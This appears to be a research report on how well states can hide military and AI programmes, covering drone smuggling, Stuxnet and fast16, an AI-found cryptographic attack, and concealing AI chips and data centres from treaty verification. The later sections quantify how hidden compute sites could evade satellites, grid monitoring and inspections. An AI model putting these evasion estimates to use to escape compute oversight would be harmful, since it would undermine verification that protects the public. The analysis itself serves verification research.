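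Russia had at least one chance to discover the plot. It banned imports of the type of solar panels and batteries the cabins carried, and Maliuk said that the SBU had to bribe customs officers. The border checks had turned up something unusual, but the officers failed to act on it.

A state can exaggerate an attack's results more easily than its preparations. Ukraine first claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them. *June 1, 2025*, an official account by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), now lists 41 as destroyed. Satellite images showed damage to at least 12, though clouds delayed some of the images and Russia may have removed wreckage. According to Janes' *Activity analysis*, the SBU targeted five bases, but the attack on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

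Israel used a similar method against Iran on 13 June. Its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, reportedly spent months smuggling in parts for hundreds of small drones in suitcases, lorries and shipping containers, according to FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025). An Israeli security source said that planning had taken years and that Mossad had set up a drone base near Tehran, according to Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* reports that the drones struck radars and communications sites minutes before more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked over 100 targets. Most public information about the smuggling comes from Israeli officials, who had good reason to make Iran worry about what else was inside its borders.

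Both forces were small enough to travel with ordinary goods, and they needed to stay secret only until their first use. The same method would be much riskier on a larger scale. Ukraine fitted its 117 drones into five lorries, about 23 in each. If each lorry had a one in 1,000 chance of being thoroughly searched, all five had a 99.5% chance of getting through. Smuggling 100,000 drones this way would take about 4,300 lorries, which would have little more than a 1% chance of all getting through.

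### Turning civilian robots into weapons

A state that wants a large force of drones or robots can let civilian companies expand production openly and convert the products later, without building a secret factory. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia showed journalists four-legged robots with rifles on their backs, similar to robots that companies sell for inspecting power stations and building sites. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The Chinese company Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, about the number of drones that Alabuga reportedly makes in a month. Few of those robots could do much on a battlefield.

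Drones are much easier to convert. An engineer fits a mount and a detonator for the explosive to an ordinary airframe, replaces the radio with one that is harder to jam and loads new software. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 farm drones a year. If the army quietly took 5% of them, it would have 5,000 a year with no visible change at the factory. If it took over the whole line in a crisis, it would get more than 8,000 a month. This would be a form of breakout, a rapid move from a permitted civilian capability to a weapon.

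Warheads are one obstacle to a quick conversion, because explosives need special storage and trained handlers. A Shahed's warhead weighs up to 90 kilograms, so arming 3,000 a month could take 270 tonnes of warheads. Analysts looking for a military drone programme might learn more from a nearby explosives store than from the assembly hall. But most large armies already fill thousands of shells and bombs, and small drones can carry adapted grenades.

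### What parts and test ranges reveal

Foreign suppliers helped expose Libya's nuclear programme, and parts could also help analysts estimate the size of a drone programme. A large order would reveal more for some of the main parts than for others.

| Part | What analysts could look for | Why it may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Bulk orders of small electric motors and the magnets inside them | Camera, racing and farm drones use the same types |
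| Batteries | Large orders of lithium cells that discharge quickly | Power tools and electric bicycles use similar cells |
| Sensors | Purchases of thermal cameras, which many states control | Ordinary cameras are cheap and good enough in daylight |
| Chips | Export records, and markings on chips in wreckage | Distributors resell small chips many times |

Thermal cameras are probably the most useful drone parts to track, because fewer companies make them. Motors are a weak indicator. A million four-rotor drones need four million motors, but if civilian manufacturers buy 40 million a year and analysts can estimate that demand only to within 10%, the military order falls within the margin of error. China would be especially hard to monitor this way because it makes most of these parts itself. Raw materials can give earlier warning. The papers on Rosatom's carbon-fibre plant revealed Russia's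 plans for drone production up to three years ahead.

Observers of a test range can learn a machine's size and speed, roughly how far it flies and how many fly together. But testers can reduce what outsiders see by choosing where and when to test. When the second F-117 crashed in Nevada in October 1987, the air force needed about 17 hours to find the wreck. An American satellite had detected a hot spot in the area, but the search team did not have that information. Engineers can also test small drones inside a large hall, where satellites cannot see them.

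Civilian flying can also provide cover for part of the work. Chinese companies have put on light shows with more than 10,000 drones in the air at once, which give engineers practice in launching, positioning and recovering very large numbers of machines. The drones mostly follow preset routes, so the shows are not evidence that they could find and attack targets as a group.

It is much harder to tell from a test how far a machine makes its own decisions. An observer may see a drone turn towards a vehicle and hit it without knowing whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Radio signals can help, because a drone that manoeuvres well with no radio link may be steering itself. Or it may be trailing a fibre-optic control cable, which many drones in Ukraine use because nobody can jam it.

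### How software changes a machine's purpose

Many camera drones can already follow a cyclist or a car. The software picks out an object in the picture, predicts where it will go next and steers the drone to keep it in view. An attack drone needs to do nearly the same thing in its last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut it off from its pilot. The main difference is that it has to close the distance instead of keeping it constant. A programmer could make that change without altering the motors, the camera or the factory.

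The owner could then send the new software to thousands of machines overnight. An inspector who had counted and photographed every drone the day before would have an accurate record of the hardware but no warning that its use had changed. Inspecting AI-enabled weapons therefore takes more than counting them. But a software update cannot supply explosives or trained crews, and software that works in a demonstration may fail against smoke, decoys or camouflage. A state that wanted to rely on the software would have to test it many times under realistic conditions, which would give outsiders some chance to notice.

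### Chinese military procurement notices

Documents can reveal a military purpose that satellites cannot. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and AI language models, translated them with a model, and checked the relevant translations against the Chinese text.

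Many of the notices are specific. In one, the military requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it requested ways to detect American ships and submarines, counter satellites or create deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the military was trying out many ideas.

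The Chinese military published these requests because it wanted bids from commercial companies that had never worked with it. Its traditional suppliers had struggled to develop this kind of technology. The military could not easily invite unknown firms to compete without telling them what it wanted, so keeping the requests secret would have excluded some of the best suppliers.

The notices are good evidence of what the military wanted in those two years, but much weaker evidence of what it has, because a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and their collection did not include classified orders. They also left most of the notices on robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so their findings are little help in estimating how many such machines China plans to buy.

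The notices are no longer online. Analysts who saved copies can still study them, but anyone starting now will find much less. If China has moved such requests to closed channels, its military AI work will be harder to follow, but it may also receive fewer bids from the small companies it was trying to reach.

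## Cyber weapons, 2005–2026

A cyber weapon is software built to damage or disable an opponent's computers or the machines those computers control. It has no airframe or assembly hall that other states could photograph or watch, so they usually learn of it only when someone uses it or leaks it. The United States and Israel prepared and used Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, for more than four years before any outsider recognised it. Another sabotage tool, fast16, went unidentified for almost 21 years.

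### What it takes to build one

Building a cyber weapon takes skilled programmers, ordinary computers and knowledge of flaws in the target's software. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An office where people write malicious software looks the same from above as one where they write payroll software, and it uses no more electricity.

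The team can also be small. Symantec, an American security company, guessed in its *Stuxnet Dossier*, an early analysis, that five to ten core developers may have needed about six months, plus testers and managers. If each of ten people has a one in 1,000 chance of going to a rival, the chance that at least one does is only about 1%.

A cyber weapon aimed at machinery leaves slightly more evidence, because its makers need a copy of the target to test it on. The Americans tested Stuxnet on centrifuges that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), they spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess the purpose. A spy who saw one of these tests might not have guessed the purpose either, because a nuclear laboratory has good reasons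 to own centrifuges.

### Stuxnet

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates the earliest trace of Stuxnet to November 2005, when someone registered internet addresses for the servers that the software would later contact and disguised them as an advertising agency. Sanger, who interviewed American, European and Israeli officials over 18 months, dates the programme to 2006, when President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to bombing Iran. Either the officials simplified the story or some preparation came before the president's approval.

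In November 2007 someone sent a copy to a public service that checks files for malicious software. No security company understood what it was. Centrifuges at Natanz began spinning out of control in 2008, and intercepted messages showed that Iranian engineers could not work out why. The attackers wanted them to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. The IAEA's cameras at the plant recorded some wreckage and showed that the Iranians had removed centrifuges that had seemed to work well, but the pictures could not show what had caused the damage.

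Langner argues in *To kill a centrifuge* that the attackers became less careful in 2009. They switched to a version of Stuxnet that spread more widely and exploited several rare flaws at once, which was bound to interest any security researcher who found it. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

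A little-known Belarusian security company reported the newer version on 17 June 2010. Officials told Sanger that a programming error had let it spread beyond Natanz on an engineer's computer. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. The newer version still contained code from the older one, and Langner thinks that without the newer version nobody might have found the older attack. McDonald and colleagues identified the 2007 sample only in 2013, and they know of other versions that nobody has recovered.

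Analysts worked out the target from where the software had spread and what equipment it checked for. About 60% of the infected computers were in Iran. Each copy also kept a list of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. This evidence did not identify the plant, and the summary of Symantec's February 2011 dossier still listed a gas pipeline or a power station as possible targets. Stronger evidence came from the software's checks for equipment labelled and arranged like that at Natanz, in groups of 164 centrifuges divided into 15 stages. Langner also studied photographs from inside the plant, some of which Iran had released after a presidential visit in 2008.

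Few states could have known Natanz in such detail, and fewer had a motive to sabotage it, but the technical studies did not conclude who was responsible. The public learned who was responsible from Sanger's unnamed officials in June 2012, and neither government has officially confirmed it. Outsiders found the weapon four years and seven months after the first server registration, and a credible account of its sponsors took two more years. This is close to the six-year median for the nuclear programmes, but by 2010 the attackers had already been using Stuxnet for about two years.

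### Flame, fast16 and the Shadow Brokers

Tools that only collect information can stay hidden longer because they don't break anything. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, which had been gathering information from Iranian officials' computers. Sanger reports that its code appeared to be at least five years old.

The much longer case of fast16 began in summer 2005, when its makers compiled the main parts. The program introduced small errors into the kind of high-precision calculations that engineers and physicists use to simulate crashes, structures or explosions. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), someone uploaded a copy to a public scanning service nearly ten years before researchers recognised it. Even in 2026 only one of the service's detection engines flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

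The first public clue to fast16 came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The files included a list of other programs that American operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether to treat each one as friendly or pull back. The leak therefore also exposed some of what the NSA knew about other hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS connected the name to the file nine years later, while searching old collections for something else.

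Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that fast16 was used against Iran and that a state, probably the United States, almost certainly built it. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, also reports Iran as the likely target. The evidence is circumstantial. One of the three simulation packages that best match the tool's targets appears in public reports on Iranian nuclear weapons research, but SentinelLABS could not identify every program that fast16 was meant to alter. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew of the tool and was not worried by it, which would fit an ally's tool as well as an American one.

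Within a month of the leak, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea had built one of the NSA's tools into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world.

### Why inspectors could not count them

An arms-control inspector can count missiles and watch a crew cut them up. Deleting a cyber weapon doesn't prove that it is gone, because it is easy to copy and a whole arsenal fits on a memory stick. It is also unclear what the inspector would count. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct samples of Stuxnet, which belonged to three variants of one program, and the program contained two separate methods of attack.

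Copies of a cyber weapon can also remain after the operation ends. Amir (2026) reports in *How the mighty have fallen* that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, apparently made with the help of AI, appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. It would do little harm to an updated computer, but anyone can study it.

A state that declared its cyber weapons would also lose many of them. Once the other side knows which flaw a cyber weapon uses, it can fix the flaw, whereas a missile is just as dangerous after an inspector has examined it. Within five weeks of the Belarusian company's report on Stuxnet, the issuing authorities had cancelled the two stolen digital certificates that had made the software look legitimate. Microsoft fixed two of the flaws within three months.

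Disclosure does not always disable a cyber weapon so quickly. A security magazine published details of one of those flaws in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it. President Obama allowed the attacks on Natanz to continue after Stuxnet escaped, and within weeks a newer version had temporarily stopped nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. But a government could not count on its rivals reacting that slowly, so it would have little reason to show inspectors its best tools.

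Inspectors would also struggle to tell offensive work from defensive work. Researchers look for flaws in the same way whether they plan to report them or exploit them, and companies pay specialists to break into their own networks. Banning the work would leave everyone's software less secure. An inspector who found a team attacking a copy of a power station's control system would still have to find out what the team meant to do with the results.

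Governments therefore know little about one another's cyber strength. Langner points out that a state can't display memory sticks at a military parade. CSBA (2012), a report from a Washington defence research institute, compared cyber weapons to air power in the 1930s, when no major power had yet used its full air force against another advanced state. Analysts then could at least count aircraft, though they often miscounted.

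### Cyber and biological programmes compared

Biological programmes are the closest match among the older cases, because they too can be small and have innocent explanations.

| | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | Laboratories, and large plants if an army wants agents by the tonne | Offices and computers, sometimes a replica of the target |
| Cover | Vaccines, medicines and research on protection | Network defence, security testing and ordinary spying |
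| Accidents | Illness and death, usually near the site | Infected computers, possibly worldwide |
| Attribution | Place, timing and the strain of microbe | Choice of target, style of code and leaks |
| What an inspector could look at | Equipment, growth medium, swabs and medical records | Staff, budgets, computer logs and test equipment |

A programmer can copy a finished cyber weapon in seconds, while a state that wants to use bacteria as a weapon must grow, store and deliver them. Biopreparat needed dozens of sites for this and related work. The bacteria will probably still work after years in a freezer, however, whereas a software company can ruin a cyber weapon with a routine update without knowing the weapon existed.

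Accidents differ in what they reveal about a secret weapon. The Sverdlovsk outbreak led investigators to the source of the anthrax but did not show what the staff there were doing with it. Stuxnet's infections led investigators to its target, and the escaped copies showed in detail what the weapon did but not who had sent it. A cyber accident is also harder to hide. Soviet officials could keep foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk for years, but nobody could retrieve the copies of Stuxnet from 100,000 infected computers in more than a hundred countries.

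An inspector would have less evidence to examine in a cyber programme. Writing software doesn't consume anything like the growth medium that exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. Inspectors might learn what a team had been doing from its computer logs, but the team could edit the logs first. Purchases of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) from private brokers might be worth tracking, though a state can avoid buying them by finding such flaws itself.

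### What AI changes

Building a frontier AI model takes data centres that satellites can see, but using a finished model can take very little computing power. One example is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a mathematical method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team including researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

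Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as unworkable before another showed how to use it. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which effectively halved the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38.

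Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) confirms the finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary published on a cryptography blog the next day, describes the model as still unreleased.

A state could do the same work almost invisibly. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $100,000 would pay for about 560 chips running for 60 hours, around a twentieth of the 10,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the lower limit for reliable satellite detection. Outsiders learned of the attack because Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it in July. Anthropic had also given advance copies to the US government. A state that found such a weakness first could have kept it secret.

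The attack on HAWK was not a usable weapon, because HAWK was not in use anywhere and its larger versions remain impractical to break. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. In the same project, the model sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by 200 to 800 times. The model took about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the method was right. Checking would delay an attacker less when the attack can simply be run, as with HAWK, because recovering a key proves that the attack works.

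Anthropic had earlier found that the same model could discover and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tested. Defenders can use this ability too, but they have to fix each flaw and install the repair on every computer, while an attacker may need only one they missed. Anthropic reports that people are already struggling to check and repair flaws as fast as models find them.

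Long before this, security specialists disagreed about how much a weak state could do. Langner argued that attackers could copy Stuxnet's methods without a major state's resources. Lindsay, a political scientist who also studied Stuxnet, concluded that turning code into a useful weapon was complicated enough to favour strong states. AI weakens Lindsay's argument where the obstacle is a shortage of experts. It helps much less with getting secret knowledge of a particular plant, access to its systems, or a set of the target's centrifuges for testing. Iran may soon provide a test of this. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports evidence that Iranian hackers are using AI to attack critical infrastructure, although Iran is not known to have built a frontier model.

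A state that uses a company's AI model can leave a new kind of evidence, because the company can keep records of what its customers ask. The state could avoid this by running a stolen or publicly downloadable model on its own chips.

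## Hiding chips and data centres, 2022–2026

A state can run a trained AI model on a few hundred chips, but training one that rivals the best takes tens of thousands and enough electricity to power them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have since moved probably several hundred thousand there. Foreign analysts know the total only to within a factor of about five and can't say where most of the chips are. They have done much better with large data centres, which they can measure and watch by satellite.

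### How much power 100,000 chips need

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts, but the server around it needs power too. A standard server with eight H100s has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, servers use about 80% of this in practice, so each chip accounts for roughly 1 kilowatt. For cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Methodology* normally adds 20% at sites run by the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere. The higher figure makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and for 100,000 chips

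100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power at about 150 megawatts, enough for roughly 120,000 American homes using an average of 1.2 kilowatts each.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of each site's power capacity for computing equipment alone, including those in its *Google Omaha* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. By the same measure, 100,000 H100s would need about 146 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add another 20% to 50%. Newer chips do more computing per watt.

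| Site | Capacity (H100e) | Power for computing (MW) | Power per 100,000 H100e (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 | 210 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 221 | 180 |
| Google Omaha, United States | 199,000 | 237 | 119 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 946 | 85 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 | 44 |

Better chips let a state hide more computing at a site of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites as small as about 10 megawatts. A site just under that limit could hold about 19,000 H100 equivalents at the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, but only about 3,400 at Horinger's efficiency. China would find it much harder to hide a project that used its own chips than one that used smuggled American ones.

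Rivals get better chips as well, so a hidden project of fixed size soon falls behind. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, a site with capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips would have been close to the record in late 2024, but would now have 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### What satellites show

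Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a data centre from company announcements, news reports and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings they found to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres without such leads. The good record of satellite monitoring comes mostly from sites that nobody was trying to hide.

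Once analysts know where to look, they can follow construction closely. FAS tracked a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved the expected opening from September 2025 to December 2026. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permits for 15.

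To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. They used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. They then calculate

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow given in a permit implies about 212.

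Few estimates are that close. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though the analysts had tuned the model with some of the same data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That figure was unrealistic for a building of its size. For the first Colossus site, the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

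Images can also show whether a building is in use. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building at Horinger but none above another, which still had a crane over it, and concluded that the second was not fully running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that infrared sensors could also pick out a working data centre, because its temperature hardly changes during the day. SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but FAS leaves infrared detection to future research.

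Some data centres are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more computing into each building, because more heat will have to be removed.

Even an accurate measurement of a site does not show who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as "possibly" owning and using the chips at Bayin Ulanqab. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026). DeepSeek plans to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them, according to the report. Satellites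 may later confirm the size of the site, but DeepSeek could change how it uses the chips without altering the building.

By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres of less than 100 megawatts that its analysts have not studied. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. They think this is probably an undercount, but an intelligence agency could still examine them one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary buildings use as much power as the smaller ones.

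### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved AI chips into China equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of sales inside China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips allegedly diverted in 12 cases, using indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The total was about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of it. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000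 at its sites. Comparing the two figures shows a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where they went. UN inspectors used the same kind of accounting on Iraq's growth medium. Most of the allegations in the 12 cases were still unproven in April 2026.

Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has direct evidence of the true rate, and the assumption is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate of 530,000 H100e implies about 130,000 in known cases after the reductions. For the same known cases, the estimate would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 165,000 at 80%.

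The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers. For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and arrives at a total of 700,000 H100e. Reporters could find the dealers because selling these chips is legal in China and dealers need customers. A military buyer could avoid the open market, so the method would be least reliable for chips bought for military use.

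An estimate linked to the newsletter ChinaTalk gives 452,000 H100e through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range. Both estimates draw on the same CNAS study of smuggling in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

C4ADS (2026) traced some of the routes in Chinese government records, company registers and Southeast Asian trade data. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, and identified owners of Megaspeed who may have ties to China.

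The purchases and shipments C4ADS found add up to about $15 million, less than 1% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS acknowledges this almost certainly understates the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Public records are therefore much better for finding routes than for estimating totals. Checks by the manufacturer also have limits. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions.

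### Knowing a total and knowing a location

Estimates of smuggling show roughly how many chips a country has, but not where they are. Analysts can use satellite images to locate data centres and judge roughly how large they are, then subtract that capacity from the estimated total. The remainder is an upper limit on what could be hidden, though most of it will usually be in companies' ordinary server rooms.

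That limit is only as accurate as the total it is based on. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than the capacity of Colossus 2. A state could therefore run a very large secret project without the total looking wrong. Better records of buyers would narrow the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like banks' identity checks on customers to learn how buyers get round its export rules.

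### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

A state that could make advanced chips itself would not have to smuggle them. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered the technology, and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

In December 2025 Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that Chinese engineers had built a prototype chipmaking machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They had finished it early that year, so the completed machine stayed out of the news for less than 12 months. The wider effort had run for about six years, which is also the median detection lag for the 11 nuclear programmes. China was open about wanting to make its own chips but hid the project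 and its progress. Foreign intelligence services may have known about both before Reuters did.

The laboratory recruited Chinese-born engineers who had worked for ASML and gave them identity cards with false names. One recruit recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers, but few of its employees knew the full scope of the work. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the buyer.

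Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters about the machine. Public evidence had already shown that China was working on the technology, but not that it had a machine. China had been offering large bonuses to chip specialists abroad since 2019, and a group led by a former ASML scientist had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor, but a satellite image would have shown only the roof. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China specialist who called the case a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

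When Reuters published its report, the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the engineers could not match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The report came at least two years before the first chips were expected, which should be early enough for other governments to tighten controls on parts and recruitment.

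### Spreading a training run over many sites

A developer normally trains a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every small step. With a newer method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each train a full copy of the model for many steps before sharing updates, which requires far less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that companies have used decentralised methods across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

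Parshall calculates how many hidden sites in the United States a two-year training run would need. A run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. The last column gives the number of random inspections a year needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the smaller run's sites.

| Chips per site (H100s) | Power per site | Sites for 10^26 FLOP | Sites for 10^27 FLOP | Inspections a year, 10^26 FLOP |
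|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | 131 | 1,313 | 2,649 |
| 128 | About 200 kW | 18 | 174 | 1,627 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 1 | 12 | 329 |

Each small site is harder to find, but a state needs more of them. Each site must also hold the whole model in its chips' memory. The memory limit in one proposed treaty would raise the number of 16-chip sites needed for the larger training run from 1,313 to almost 34,000.

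A 16-chip island uses as much power as about 20 American households and runs day and night, so it would stand out on a home's electricity meter and on most business meters. Parshall therefore considers islands hidden behind the meters of larger businesses that use at least five times as much power. There are about 235,000 suitable hosts in the United States. If k of N possible hosts hold hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

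1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 131 islands of hidden chips, about 5,300 visits over two years would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding some of the chips. This assumes that they never overlook hidden chips in a building they visit. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections every year.

Each host also adds people who might talk, as do the electricians and internet suppliers. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip island would need a technician's visit about once a year. One or two technicians could look after 130 islands, but only if the sites were close together, which would concentrate the extra load on one part of the grid.

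Electricity companies have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared readings at different points on its network to find the missing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that the method works, though the theft had already grown very large.

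The method is much less useful against a government. Parshall assumes investigators can trust the meters and the power company, which makes sense when a state is looking for private offenders on its own territory. A government hiding its own project could falsify the readings or, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, generate the power off the grid.

Time is a more serious constraint on a state. Parshall allows two years for a training run because a longer one would be overtaken by a run that started later with better chips and methods, but this assumes that an agreement has slowed AI progress. At today's pace of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. To complete 10^27 FLOP in that time, a state would need about 107,000 H100s, enough to fill more than 50 of the 2,048-chip sites. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could do the work in about two weeks.

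### Underground, underwater and disguised sites

A state could put many chips in a mine or tunnel, disguise the digging as mining and generate its own power. Technicians could reach the chips easily. But almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a 140-megawatt site would have to release nearly 140 megawatts of heat through vents or water pipes. Excavation also takes time and leaves spoil. Western intelligence services watched the tunnels at Fordow for years before Iran finished the plant. Ground sensors can help find underground construction, but only if someone places them close enough.

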